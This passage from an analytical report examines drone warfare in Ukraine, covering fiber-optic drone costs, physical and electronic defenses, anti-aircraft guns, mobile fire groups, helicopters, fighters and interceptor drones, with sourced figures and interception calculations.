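The Moscow Times (2026) reports that standard telecommunications fiber in China rose from 16 yuan ($2.33) per kilometer in early 2025 to 40 yuan ($5.80) in January 2026. Drone makers have faced steeper increases. Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* reports a rise from $4–5 per kilometer to $20 and sometimes $30, and DroneXL (2026), a trade site, reports an eightfold increase for Ukrainian buyers. Nordsint (2026), an investigative group, ordered 500 ready-wound 50 km spools from a company in Hangzhou at an average of $27.80 per kilometer, or $1,390 per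 spool. Jajcay put the materials for a whole radio FPV sortie at about $500.

The cause of the shortage is disputed. The American Ceramic Society attributes higher prices mainly to military drones, while other reports give more weight to AI data centers. RBC-Ukraine reports that Russia bought almost 60 million km of fiber in 2025, or 10.5% of world production, but the Kyiv Post's estimate of 50 to 60 million km covers Russia and Ukraine together. Producing 50,000 drones a month with 20 km spools would take 12 million km a year, so either much of the fiber went into ordinary cables or the two countries built far more drones than they have claimed. New factories for preforms, the glass rods from which manufacturers draw fiber, take 18 to 24 months to build, so supply cannot grow quickly.

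### Stopping a drone that cannot be jammed

Defenders have to stop a fiber-optic drone physically or attack its crew. A soldier with a rifle has almost no chance of hitting one at 300 meters, one of Molloy's interviewees said, so demand for hunting shotguns has soared. Nets over roads keep some drones away from vehicles. Ukrainian troops have also laid barbed wire that a small motor rotates to catch and break the fibers on the ground.

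Armor also helps. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, reports that suitably modified vehicles can take 10 to 15 FPV hits and suffer only repairable damage. He also found that both sides locate and strike FPV pilots, including those flying fiber-optic drones, which has forced pilots farther from the front. Launching from farther back uses up much of a drone's range. Most FPV kills in 2025 took place within 3 km either side of Ukraine's forward positions.

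These accounts do not give the share of fiber-optic drones that each measure stops. Watling's figures combine radio and fiber-optic drones, and the shotgun evidence is footage that probably leaves out most misses. The published data are not yet enough to tell whether physical defenses have made up for the loss of jamming.

### Terminal guidance in use and in advertising

Terminal guidance takes over in the last part of the flight, where a jammer at the target is strongest. The pilot marks a target in the video, and software follows that patch of the image and steers the drone toward it, even if the radio link fails. Soldiers often call this "pixel lock". Before it was available, a pilot who expected to lose the signal could only climb, point the drone at the target and hope momentum would carry it there.

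Both Molloy and DroneXL (2026) say that terminal guidance is used in combat. According to DroneXL, a human still chooses the target for the most effective AI-guided drones in Ukraine, and the software flies only the last stretch. Ukrainian crews were unimpressed with its accuracy in August 2025. An experienced weapons officer told Watling that his pilots would never use pixel lock if they could keep the video feed, because pixel lock made them much less effective against most targets. It did help against air defense systems, other drones and the antennas of electronic warfare units, which have fairly regular outlines. These interviews are more than a year old, so current software may be better than the crews described.

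Sellers promise more than this. Nordsint's order included modules for tracking moving vehicles and infantry, so such equipment is on the market, but the order is not evidence of how well it works in battle. An industry report covered by DroneXL predicts that better onboard computers will let drones make their own decisions in real time. Makers of interceptor drones are also working toward full autonomy, but one of Molloy's interviewees said they "are not there yet".

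### Is jamming obsolete?

Jamming has lost much of its value where fiber-optic drones are common. The Institute for the Study of War says that for three years, dense air defenses and electronic warfare kept both armies from using aircraft or drones to choke off supplies behind the front, until Russia adapted its drones in 2025. *The “Waiters” Are Everywhere, Trench Electronic Warfare and Mortars Are Dying Out* quotes Shutyi, whose brigade had little use for its first jammers.

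Shutyi explains in that article that Russia still launches radio FPV drones because it cannot make enough fiber-optic kits, and that these outdated drones still keep electronic warfare units busy. Watling wrote in October 2025 that jamming could effectively close an area to radio FPV drones. The most successful Ukrainian assault units jam heavily before and during an attack, although this interferes with their own drones, and rely more on unguided artillery in the meantime. According to Forces News, RUSI's Justin Bronk rates Russia's counter-drone defenses as the best in the world, partly because its ground forces have electronic warfare systems at every level.

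How much protection a jammer still gives depends on the mix of drones. If it stops 31% of radio FPV drones, as in Jajcay's record, and no fiber-optic ones, it would stop about 26 of 100 incoming FPV drones when 15% are fiber-optic and about 12 when 60% are. Drones that fly hundreds of kilometers cannot use fiber, so satellite-navigation jamming is still useful against them, though better antennas and higher speeds make it less effective.

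Watling and Bronk stress that jamming burdens attackers, and that burden now includes heavy, expensive spools of optical fiber. If defenders switched their jammers off for good, attackers could go back to cheaper radio drones and carry another kilogram of explosives in place of the spool.

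## Guns, mobile fire groups and aircraft

Guns work against drones no matter how the drones navigate, and gun ammunition is cheap compared with missiles. But Western armies had given up most of their anti-aircraft guns. Germany phased out the Gepard, a tracked vehicle with a radar and two 35 mm cannon, and dissolved its army air defense force in the early 2010s. Urbancik (2026) explains in *Four years of Gepard in Ukraine* that the Gepard was expensive to run and that attacks by low-flying aircraft seemed increasingly unlikely. The army switched to lighter weapons such as the shoulder-fired Stinger missile. Since 2022 Germany has delivered at least 55 Gepards to Ukraine, and it now plans to buy around 600 Skyrangers, a newer gun system, for itself.

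### Hitting a small moving target

A gunner has to aim at the point where the drone will be when the shell arrives. If a cannon shell averages 800 meters a second, it needs 3.75 seconds to travel 3 km. A Shahed flying at 200 km/h moves about 210 meters in that time, and a jet-powered one at 500 km/h moves about 520 meters. A Shahed's wingspan is only 2.5 meters, and if the gunner misjudges the drone's speed by 5%, the shell misses the slower one by about 10 meters and the faster one by about 26.

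Radar-directed guns measure the drone's speed and course and calculate where to aim. An ordinary shell still has to hit the drone directly, so the Gepard fires up to 1,100 rounds a minute. Skynex and Skyranger can also fire timed shells, which burst just in front of the drone and scatter metal pellets in its path, so a near miss is enough. A machine gunner has neither radar aiming nor timed shells and has to get much closer to the drone.

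Gepard crews need few shells to down a Shahed. Ukrainian operators report that a burst of 7 to 11 rounds is often enough and that the average is around 20 to 30, according to Litnarovych in *Russian Drones Came One After Another. Ukraine's Gepard Crew Shot Down 17*. Turko (2025), in *How many rounds does it take for Gepard to down Shahed drone?*, reports that one crew commander said his first success took 11 rounds at a distance of 3 km. These are crews' own accounts of successful engagements, so they may leave out ammunition spent on drones that got away.

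Germany paid Rheinmetall $181 million to restart ammunition production and make 300,000 rounds, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just solved the hardest math problem in modern air defense*. That is about $600 a round, including the restart. A kill that takes 20 to 30 rounds therefore costs $12,000 to $18,000 in ammunition, roughly a third to a half of the estimated $35,000 price of a Russian-built Shahed.

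| Weapon | Reach | Rounds per kill | Ammunition cost per kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy machine gun | Drones below about 2 km altitude | No reliable figure | Low per round |
| Gepard | 4 km, and up to 3 km altitude | Often 7–11, on average 20–30 | About $4,000–18,000 |
| Infantry shotgun | Best within 50 m, at most about 100 m | No reliable figure | Low per shell |

The Gepard's range in the table comes from Army Recognition. Ukraine also uses Skynex, Skyranger and the British Terrahawk Paladin, but its General Staff names them without giving rounds or cost per kill.

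### Shotguns at the front

Shotguns are a soldier's last defense against small drones. The pellets spread out, and damage to a single propeller can bring down a quadcopter. European Security & Defence reports that in a test cited by the gunmaker Benelli, up to 25 of the 350 tungsten pellets in a special shell hit a target the size of a small drone at 75 meters. Three hits are often considered enough. But an FPV drone flying at 60 km/h covers the last 50 meters in three seconds, so the soldier may get only one or two shots, probably while frightened and on the move. Computerized rifle sights, which delay the shot until the aim is right, extend the range to as much as 250 meters, according to their manufacturer.

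The anti-aircraft gunners of Ukraine's 155th Brigade reported hitting 798 aerial targets in November 2026, including 568 FPV drones, according to UA.News' *Anti-aircraft gunners from the 155th Brigade struck nearly 800 aerial targets* (2026). That is more than one an hour, which gives an idea of the workload of front-line air defenders. The brigade did not specify the weapons or say how many drones got past, so the total does not measure how well shotguns work.

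### A night with a mobile fire group

Ukraine formed its mobile fire groups in 2022 to strengthen air defense quickly. A typical group has two or three people, a pickup truck and a heavy machine gun. Crews rate the American Browning M2 with a thermal sight as the best heavy machine gun, according to Frontliner's *The fight against Shaheds*. The sight shows the heat of the drone's engine, so the gunner does not need a searchlight, which would reveal the truck's position. Some groups carry Igla or Stinger missiles for faster targets.

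With enough warning from the sensor network, the crew drives to a point on the drone's route, where the gunner watches the sky in the expected direction until the drone comes close. If a machine gun could reach 2 km, a Shahed passing directly overhead at low altitude would be within range for at most 72 seconds. The useful firing time is shorter, because the gunner first has to find the drone and accuracy is poor at the edge of that range. It is shorter still if the drone passes to one side.

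The warning often comes too late. A group commander with the call sign "Usach" told Frontliner that his crew often receives it when they can already hear the drone, which may then be only seconds from leaving their range. The crew also has to keep changing position, partly because Russia hunts fire groups. Another soldier described Shaheds carrying FPV drones or mines to target these groups.

Aviation expert Valerii Romanenko told Frontliner that adding more pickup trucks will not fix the problem. He wants mobile fire groups to have radars weighing about 30 kg that report a target's position, speed and altitude in real time. UA.News' *Butusow stwierdził, że rozwój obrony przeciwlotniczej na Ukrainie pozostaje w tyle* (2026) reports that Yurii Butusov, who commands a Ukrainian drone company, argued in December 2026 that machine-gun turrets should by now have automatic target tracking. He still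 considers machine-gun crews a useful and inexpensive last line of defense against slow drones.

### Why the groups' share of kills fell

In late 2023 mobile fire groups shot down about 40% of the drones in what was then a record attack. Their share had earlier reached 50%, but only in attacks where that meant 5 to 10 drones, an Air Force spokesman said in Ukrinform's *Drone attack*. The groups did better in the north, where they made 28 of the 55 kills on the record night, according to Militarnyi's *40% of Shahed Drones Destroyed by Mobile Air Defense Teams*. Ukrinform reported that on another night they made 67% of the kills there, although that was just nine drones.

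Russia responded by flying Shaheds higher. The Air Force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, told the German broadcaster DW that drones at about 2 km were becoming harder for the mobile fire groups to intercept. Usach said drones now climb as soon as they reach his position, so his crew can only watch and report them. Gepards can still reach these altitudes, but there are far fewer Gepards than mobile fire groups.

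There is no recent official figure for the groups' share, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Ukraine's "small" air defense shot down more than 2,100 targets in April 2026, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's "small" air defence downs over 2,100 Russian assets in one month* (2026). That total includes kills by helicopters and interceptor drones, which by February already accounted for about a third of all drone kills. The groups' share may therefore have fallen partly because other weapons were stopping more drones.

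Fire groups can still shoot down low-flying Shaheds. A video published in May 2026 shows one group destroying a Shahed that was flying very low to avoid radar, according to *Mobile fire group destroyed Russian Shahed at extremely low altitude*. Drones can fly high to avoid machine guns, but radar then detects them more easily, so the groups hinder Russia even when they cannot fire.

### Defending a point and covering a country

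Guns are best at defending a single site, such as a power station, because a drone attacking the site has to fly within range of a gun placed beside it. With a range of 4 km, a Gepard has about 72 seconds to fire at a Shahed approaching at 200 km/h and 29 seconds at one flying at 500 km/h. A burst of 25 rounds takes less than two seconds, so once the crew has a track, it can fire several bursts even at a jet-powered drone. In June 2026 a Gepard crew in the Khmelnytskyi region reported shooting down 17 drones in one night that arrived seconds apart from the same direction. An interceptor crew that needs minutes for each engagement could hardly have kept up.

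The same short range makes guns a poor way to cover a country. A gun with a range of 4 km covers about 50 square kilometers, so covering all of Ukraine once would take about 12,000 Gepards. Ammunition would also run short. Germany ordered 300,000 rounds, and Forces News' *Ukraine's drone-killing Gepards to get resupply of vital high-explosive ammo* reports a further 180,000. At 25 rounds per drone, these would be enough for about 19,000 drones, or roughly three months of Russian launches at the 2026 rate.

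Ukraine instead places many cheap teams in deep belts behind its borders and the front. RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026), an air war update by Justin Bronk, points out that this takes a lot of people. Suppose 500 machine-gun groups are spread at random over a belt 1,000 km long and 100 km deep, and each can fire at drones passing within 2 km on either side. A drone crossing the belt then comes within range of two groups on average. If each group has a 20% chance of shooting it down, the belt stops about a third of the drones. Doubling the number of groups to 1,000 raises that to more than half, but the belt can't stop drones that fly too high for machine guns.

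Early warning can help a mobile fire group more than extra trucks. Five minutes' warning lets a truck drive 5 km at 60 km/h, which widens the strip the group can defend from 4 km to as much as 14 km. If the first warning is the sound of the drone's engine, the group can defend only the area where it is parked. By July 2026, short-range teams together were making most of Ukraine's kills of propeller-driven Shaheds and Gerbera decoys, according to RUSI. But these teams had thousands of interceptor drones as well as guns and shoulder-fired missiles.

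### Helicopters and light aircraft

Helicopters can bring machine guns within range of drones that fly too high for guns on the ground. Ukraine's Mi-8s have day and night cameras and the M134, a fast-firing machine gun with rotating barrels. One navy crew shot down 12 Shaheds in three hours, according to Militarnyi's *Navy Mi-8 Destroyed 12 Shahed Drones in Just 3 Hours*. Helicopters shot down more than 3,200 Shahed-type drones between August 2024 and August 2025, according to Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi (The Kyiv Independent, 2025). Russia launched about 30,000 long-range drones from February to August 2025, so helicopters shot down at most about a tenth of those launched over the full year.

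Helicopters can do much better where they are available. Syrskyi said they sometimes stop up to 40% of the drones in their sectors, depending on the weather, according to Khomenko in *Ukraine Turns Helicopters Into Drone Hunters With Surprising Success Rate*. Ukraine also uses light propeller aircraft, including a converted An-28 transport plane with a side-firing machine gun and interceptor drones under its wing. In August 2026, an official video showed a Mi-8 carrying at least three interceptor drones (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukrainian Mi-8 carries at least three interceptor UAVs in Independence Day video*). Interceptor drones let a crew attack from farther away, because a Shahed's exploding warhead can throw debris into a nearby aircraft.

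Hunting drones in crowded airspace also risks friendly fire. *Russian air defense shot down its own $16 million Ka-52*, which summarizes a Forbes article, describes how a Russian ground team shot down a helicopter on the same anti-drone mission. One crew member died. In October 2026 a Ukrainian Telegram channel claimed that a Russian Su-35 fighter had mistakenly shot down a Mi-8 during a drone attack (Taradiuk, 2026, *Russian Mi-8 helicopter reportedly shot down in friendly-fire incident over Voronezh Oblast*). That claim is harder to trust because it comes from the opposing side.

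### Fighters and guided rockets

Fighters can reach a distant drone quickly, but their speed makes a slow target awkward to shoot. A fighter flying at 900 km/h approaches a 200 km/h Shahed from behind at 194 meters a second and closes the last kilometer in about five seconds. Bronk said in Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively* (2026) that pilots have to get quite close to see such a small drone, which puts them in danger from its fragments. A jet-powered Shahed flying at 500 km/h makes this part of the interception easier because the same pilot has about nine seconds.

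F-16 pilots use the cannon against drones when they can, to save their missiles for use against cruise missiles. In November 2026, Ukraine's Air Force said that one pilot had shot down nine drones with the cannon in a single flight (Mukhina, 2026, *Just get into range*). The cannon holds 511 rounds, so he used fewer than 60 per drone on average.

The APKWS II, or AGR-20, is a guided rocket that reaches farther than a gun and costs about $30,000, compared with several hundred thousand dollars for an air-to-air missile. A pod on the aircraft tracks the drone and points a laser at it, and the rocket steers toward the reflected light. The laser needs reasonable visibility, so cloud or fog can prevent a shot. An F-16 can carry up to 28 of the rockets. The first public footage of a Ukrainian F-16 apparently using one against a drone came from the night of February 16–17, 2026, according to Interia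 GeekWeek's *F-16 strzelają w Shahedy tanimi rakietami. APKWS II zmienia zasady gry* (2026).

It is unclear how many drones the F-16s have shot down. RUSI put the total at well over 2,500 in July 2026, and Ukraine's Air Force commander gave a similar figure in September, as Militarnyi's *Over 600 Missiles and 2,500 UAVs* (2026) reports. On November 6, *Ukrainische F-16-Piloten schossen 4700 russische Drohnen ab* (Alama, 2026) gave a total of about 4,700. Fighters were busy with jet-powered drones that autumn, but an increase of 2,200 would equal most of the 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds that all of Ukraine's defenses stopped in October. The September figure may have been out of date.

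Ukraine's General Staff said in October that F-16s, Mirages and MiG-29s play a key part against jet-powered drones. Over three months, Ukraine's defenses as a whole stopped nearly 60% of Russia's jet-powered Geran-4s, and up to 80% in some attacks, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*. Mobile fire groups have also shot some down with shoulder-fired missiles. The aviation expert Kostiantyn Kryvolap claims that aircraft account for about 80% of the jet-powered drones shot down (24 Канал's *F-16 і МіГ-29 збивають 80% реактивних "Шахедів"* (2026)), but this is not an official figure.

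If Kryvolap were right, aircraft would have shot down about 2,150 jet-powered drones in October. At three per flight, that would have taken more than 700 flights. RUSI had warned in July that hunting drones was using up fighters' flying hours at an unsustainable rate, because the jets eventually need long factory overhauls. Bronk wants Ukraine to leave propeller-driven drones to ground teams, helicopters and light aircraft. Most of these alternatives are too slow to catch jet-powered drones.

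### Shaheds that carry missiles

Russia has begun arming some Shaheds to threaten the aircraft that hunt them. Haladei's *First known Shahed drone carrying air-to-air missile destroyed by Ukrainian forces* (2025) reports that Ukrainian radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov described the first known Shahed with an R-60 air-to-air missile on December 1, 2025. A version with a shoulder-fired missile followed in January. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's drones are trying to dogfight. They probably can't beat F-16s* (2026) lists three documented cases by May and reports no known aircraft losses to them. The true number of cases is probably higher, because Militarnyi's *Russians Fit Shahed Drones with R-60 Missile Mock-Ups* (2026) reports that R-60s have turned up repeatedly in wreckage, including on jet-powered drones.

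A remote operator has to spot the aircraft on video and turn the whole drone toward it before firing. Euromaidan Press points out that the video is delayed, which makes a fast fighter very hard to target. Helicopters and the An-28 are more exposed because they are slower and less maneuverable. Russia also fits dummy missiles to frighten aircrews and attract interceptor drones, which can keep helicopters at a distance or waste interceptor crews' time.

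A Shahed without a missile can also endanger a helicopter. On June 30, 2026, four crew members of a Ukrainian Mi-8 died while intercepting drones in the Poltava region. They had shot down two Shaheds before a third hit the helicopter, according to a local community's account in Bagnet's *На Полтавщині екіпаж Мі‑8 збив два Shahed, але третій уразив вертоліт*. His commander said the gunner, Mykhailo Deriaha, had shot down 273 drones during his service.

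## Interceptor drones

Machine guns cannot reach high-flying drones, and fighters are too expensive to send after every Shahed. Ukraine therefore also uses interceptor drones, which Yurii Cherevashenko, a deputy commander of the air force, describes as the middle layer of the defense, according to 24 Канал. They ram their targets or explode beside them, and most are fast FPV models with several rotors.

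An interceptor drone is much slower and cheaper than an air defense missile. A Patriot missile flies at several times the speed of sound, finds its target by radar and costs over $3 million, while a missile for the smaller NASAMS system costs slightly over $1 million, according to Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026). Most interceptor drones fly at 300 to 400 km/h, cost a few thousand dollars at most and carry less than a kilogram of explosive. A pilot usually has to see the target through the drone's camera and steer into it. If the pilot finds no target, some models can land and fly again. Interceptor drones are too slow and too light to stop missiles, according to the Kyiv Independent's *One critical shortage keeps Ukraine's interceptor drones from blocking out Russia's Shaheds*.

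### Sting, P1-Sun and Octopus

The Sting, made by the Ukrainian group Wild Hornets, has four rotors and a range of about 25 km. Ukrainian forces first used Skyfall's P1-Sun in combat in November 2025. OKDIARIO's *Ukraine's cheap interceptor drone, nicknamed 'the little bird'* reports that a newer version, the P1-Sun Long, can climb to 9,000 meters, operate 34 km from its launch point and chase a target for up to 17 minutes. The Octopus has a thermal camera and software that locks on to an enemy drone. Fixed-wing models such as the VB140 Flamingo can pursue reconnaissance drones up to 50 km away.

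In the table, the Sting's price comes from the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026), and the Octopus's price comes from Digi24's *Experți militari ucraineni au doborât primele drone iraniene Shahed în Orientul Mijlociu*. The P1-Sun's speed and output come from Babel's *SkyFall представила нову версію дрона-перехоплювача P1-SUN, який збиває реактивні Shahed*.

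| Interceptor | Top speed | Price | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sting | Over 300 km/h | About $2,300 | No reliable figure |
| P1-Sun | 310 km/h | About $1,000 | Capacity of 50,000 a month, according to Skyfall |
| Octopus | No reliable figure | A few thousand dollars | No reliable figure |

Average prices for interceptors vary by source. Outlook India, citing Reuters, reports that Ukraine's current interceptors typically cost less than $2,000. A defense ministry adviser gave an average of up to $3,000 in NV's *P1-Sun interceptors shot down over 3,000 Shahed drones in 2026* (2026), and Military Times gives $3,000 to $5,000. Cameras and guidance equipment differ between versions, which may explain part of the spread.

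Ukraine produced 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine (2026). Deliveries to front-line units rose from about 1,000 a day to more than 1,500 a day in December and January. The manufacturer Skyfall alone has a claimed capacity of more than 1,600 a day, but its actual deliveries may be lower.

### From the first kills to mass supply

Ukrainian crews first used FPV drones against slow reconnaissance aircraft such as the Russian Orlan, which flies at 100 to 140 km/h. Shaheds required faster interceptors. In 2025 Serhii Sternenko, whose foundation supplies drones to the army, told DW that troops had already shot down Shaheds "several times" with purpose-built interceptors. Early that summer, crews began shooting down Shaheds regularly. In July President Volodymyr Zelensky set a goal of 1,000 interceptors a day, but in late October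 he expected only 500 to 800 a day in November.

By the end of winter, interceptor drones accounted for 30% of the aerial targets Ukraine destroyed, according to a statement by Cherevashenko reported in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Valentyna Romanenko, 2026). The commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said they made up more than 70% of Shahed kills around Kyiv in February. By early May, Cherevashenko put the national share at about 40% and expected it to grow as the weather improved.

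On May 21, 2026, Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that the share of Shaheds shot down by interceptor drones had doubled in four months, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed interception rate by interceptor drones doubles over past four months* (2026). The headline of Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months* misstates this as a doubling of the overall interception rate, which could not have doubled because Ukraine was already stopping more than 80% of Russia's drones in January.

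Fedorov added that interceptor deliveries had grown 2.6-fold and Shahed launches by 35%. He described the 35% rise as monthly, but the Monitor's launch figures fit a single rise of about that size much better than one repeated every month. Doubling the share of Shaheds shot down by interceptors while launches rose 35% means about 2.7 times as many kills, close to the 2.6-fold growth in deliveries. The gain therefore seems to have come from more interceptors and crews to use them, with little change in the number of interceptors needed per kill.

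The official shares are hard to reconcile. Syrskyi had already credited interceptor drones with most Shahed kills by October 2025, and a share above half cannot double unless it falls first. Cherevashenko counts all aerial targets, while Fedorov and Syrskyi refer to Shaheds, so the three may be measuring different things. The 30% for February has some support. Ukraine stopped about 4,400 long-range drones that month, and the roughly 1,500 drones that Syrskyi says interceptors destroyed would be about a third of them, although his count may include some reconnaissance drones.

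Larger totals mostly count drones shot down at the front. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine says it shot down 33,000 Russian drones in March* (2026) reports that Ukraine used "interceptor systems" to destroy 33,000 drones of various types in one month. Russia launched about 6,500 long-range drones that March, so most of the 33,000 must have been smaller ones. The interceptor crews of Alfa, a special operations unit, also include Lancets and reconnaissance drones with Shaheds in their record of 2,220 kills for 2025, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU's Alfa sets record for shooting down enemy aircraft-type UAVs*.

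### How many launches a kill takes

The best public figures for the success rate of interceptor drones are Syrskyi's for February 2026. Military Times reports that interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties that month and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones. That is a success rate of about 24%.

Other official figures are far higher. The National Security and Defense Council gives a "mission success rate" above 60%, and Zelensky gave an average of 68%, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Interceptor Drones Now Account for 30% of Air Defense Kills* (2026). These figures could be consistent with Syrskyi's if a mission means an attempt to stop one drone with several interceptors. At 24% per launch, a crew that can launch up to three interceptors at the same drone would stop it 56% of the time, or 67% with up to four. The lower rate may also include flights that never found a target.

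To have a 90% chance of stopping a drone, a crew would need nine interceptors if each launch had a 24% chance of success, but only three if the chance were 60%.

Crews and manufacturers report still better results. One Sting crew told UNITED24 Media that it succeeded in about 95% of its sorties and lost at most one drone in ten, even at minus 30 degrees. Skyfall claims 80 to 100% for the P1-Sun, depending on the weather and the pilot's experience. Both claims could be true of skilled crews with good radar, but journalists tend to visit the best crews, and Skyfall is selling the drone. Syrskyi's figure covers both good and bad crews, but only for one winter month. Cloud hides targets and cold drains batteries in winter, so the average may be better in summer.

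Skyfall's running total of kills also calls for caution, because there is no public audit of it. In early March, Reuters reported more than 1,500 Shahed kills. The defense ministry adviser gave more than 3,000 for 2026 alone by April 23, and Skyfall claimed totals of more than 3,500 in June and 5,500 in July. The last two figures would mean that one type of interceptor made about 2,000 kills within a few weeks, which is possible given how many drones Russia launched.

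Crews can tolerate a low success rate because the interceptors are cheap. "Even if you use 50 drones to shoot down one Shahed, it's worth it," a crew commander named Borys told Reuters. He was stressing the value of a kill, not reporting a measured rate. At four launches per kill, a crew would spend less than $10,000 on Sting interceptors for each drone it stopped.

### Catching a drone from behind

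An interceptor chasing a drone from behind closes the gap only at the difference between their speeds, so one that is 30 km/h faster and starts 5 km behind takes 10 minutes to catch up. Against a propeller-driven Shahed flying at 185 km/h, the interceptor would cover almost 36 km in that time, which is farther than most interceptors can fly.

| Interceptor | Target | Time to close 5 km | Distance the interceptor flies |
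|---|---|---|---|
| 215 km/h | 185 km/h | 10 minutes | 36 km |
| 310 km/h | 185 km/h | 2.4 minutes | 12 km |
| 310 km/h | 300 km/h | 30 minutes | 155 km |
| 370 km/h | 300 km/h | 4.3 minutes | 26 km |
| 370 km/h | 500 km/h | Never | No limit |
| 600 km/h | 500 km/h | 3 minutes | 30 km |

At 310 km/h, a P1-Sun is comfortably faster than an ordinary Shahed, but it falls more than 3 km behind a jet-powered Shahed flying at 500 km/h every minute. The Kyiv Independent gives top speeds of 500 km/h for the Geran-4 and 600 km/h for the Geran-5, but Ukrainian military data seen by Reuters put the speeds of jet-powered drones between 240 and 500 km/h. Borys Dolyna, who commands an interceptor company, said crews could catch some of them when they slowed down to maneuver. He added that Russia was installing equipment that detects an approaching object and automatically speeds the drone up.

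A slower interceptor can still hit a faster drone if it starts ahead of it. Draw a line from the drone to the interceptor, and let *θ* be the angle between that line and the drone's course. If the drone flies straight and the interceptor is the slower of the two, they can meet only when *θ* is less than 90 degrees and

sin *θ* ≤ *v*ᵢ / *v*ₜ,

where *v*ᵢ is the interceptor's speed and *v*ₜ is the drone's.

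For a P1-Sun and a Shahed flying at 500 km/h, the ratio is 0.62 and the largest workable angle is about 38 degrees. If radar detects the drone 20 km away and the crew needs one minute to launch, the drone covers more than 8 km before the interceptor takes off. The crew can then reach it only if its course passes within about 8 km of the launch site. Against a propeller-driven Shahed, the same crew could also attack from the side or from behind. Jet-powered drones therefore shrink the area that each crew protects, so covering the same city requires more crews or earlier warning.

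Meeting a drone head-on leaves the pilot little time to aim. A P1-Sun and a 500 km/h drone approach each other at 225 meters a second. If the pilot first sees the target at 500 meters, the interceptor reaches it in about two seconds, compared with 14 seconds when chasing a propeller-driven Shahed from behind. The calculation assumes that the drone holds its course. Cherevashenko considers jet-powered drones especially dangerous because operators can change their route and altitude in flight.

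### The July 2026 trial and the first jet-powered interceptors

In early July 2026 the Ukrainian military invited a large group of manufacturers to test interceptors against jet-powered drones. Two people familiar with the test told Reuters that several prototypes became difficult to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 km/h. Others crashed into fields and forests. An industry source said some were also too large and took too long to launch, a serious fault when a target is within reach for only a few minutes.

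*Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that eight manufacturers had said the previous winter that their interceptors were ready. By the time of the Reuters report, more than 60 companies were working on the problem, but only a handful had shown results. A senior engineer on one program told the Kyiv Independent in August that his team already had prototypes that were fast enough and cost little more than its existing models, but he did not give combat results.

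Skyfall presented the P1-Sun JetKiller, its interceptor for jet-powered drones, at the Farnborough air show on July 20. It has a top speed of 370 km/h, a range of 30 km and a flight time of 15 minutes, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian defense firm Skyfall unveils new 'JetKiller' interceptor drone* (2026). Skyfall said that the JetKiller had shot down more than ten jet-powered Shaheds in combat tests and that serial production would begin in August. The JetKiller cannot catch a Geran-4 at full speed from behind, so it probably hit slower jets or started in front of its targets. The Geran-4 can also outrun the Lancer 7, an American interceptor. *Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 can outrun the American Lancer 7 interceptor drone* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the manufacturer has given some Lancers to Ukrainian units but has disclosed no interceptions.

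Other developers turned to jet engines. On August 14 Fedorov, by then a former minister, announced that jet-powered interceptors capable of 600 km/h were in combat testing. A week later the defense ministry said the first model, the Alexa Spatium, had entered service. It takes off from a mobile catapult, carries television and infrared cameras, and can return if it finds no target. According to *Alexa Spatium vs. "Gerans" and "Shaheds"*, the ministry says tests confirmed the manufacturer's performance claims, but it gave no number of kills. An interceptor flying at 600 km/h would be 100 km/h faster than a Geran-4, as shown in the table, but no faster than a Geran-5 at its top speed.

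Ukraine has since stopped a growing share of jet-powered Shaheds. In September Zelensky put the rate at 55%, which matches UNN's count of about 1,500 out of 2,730 drones (*Ukrainian interceptors are already shooting down more than half of jet-powered "Shaheds"*, 2026). Those figures may cover only part of the month, since the defense ministry later listed 1,935 jet-powered drones shot down in September. *From laser to F-16 cannon* (Katola, 2026) reports that about a third got through in October. In the last full week of November, Ukraine destroyed 871 of 1,126, or 77%, according to UA.News.

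Interceptor drones may have contributed only a small part of this. UNN's headline credits them with the September result, but the figure covers every kind of defense, including electronic warfare. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) considers it "highly likely" that Ukraine stopped 56 of 74 jets on November 3 because it used interceptors better, but this is an inference, because Ukraine did not say what had stopped them. The General Staff said in October, according to The Kyiv Independent, that some of the new interceptors under test had shot down "dozens" of jet-powered Gerans. Even 100 would be less than 4% of the 2,688 jets that Ukraine stopped in October alone.

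In September a military spokesperson said that jet interceptors were doing well in tests and that the harder task was producing them on the scale of the older models (Mukhina, 2026, *Credit to the Russians, they know how to scale*).

### Crews, radar and weather

Ukraine seems to have had more interceptors than it could send after Shaheds. At 1,500 deliveries a day, units would have received about 42,000 in February, nearly seven times the 6,300 sorties that Syrskyi reported. Some of the rest went to training and reserves, and many were probably used against small drones at the front. But a shortage of crews and radar may also explain the gap. Yuriy Kasianov, a former leader of a long-range drone team, complained to the Kyiv Independent in October 2025 that every interceptor needs an experienced operator, a team and a radar station.

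At that time, the deputy commander of four air defense units north of Kyiv said that only one of them was even training with interceptors. By April 2026, Ukraine had about a thousand crews. If it had that many in February, the average crew launched about six interceptors that month and shot down one or two drones. Crews can engage only drones that fly through their zone, so many may spend most nights waiting.

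Pilots' skill varies widely. A 21-year-old pilot with the call sign "Ottoman" had shot down around 60 Shaheds by October 2025, and his comrades credited him with 200 other drones. The army sent him around the country to teach. Skyfall says its academy has trained more than 20,000 military personnel and that a pilot can fly its P1-Sun interceptor from another city or from abroad. Remote piloting would let one expert serve several launch sites if the connection holds. In February 2026, a Starlink shutdown aimed at Russian forces also disrupted Ukrainian units and left parts of the front unable to intercept drones.

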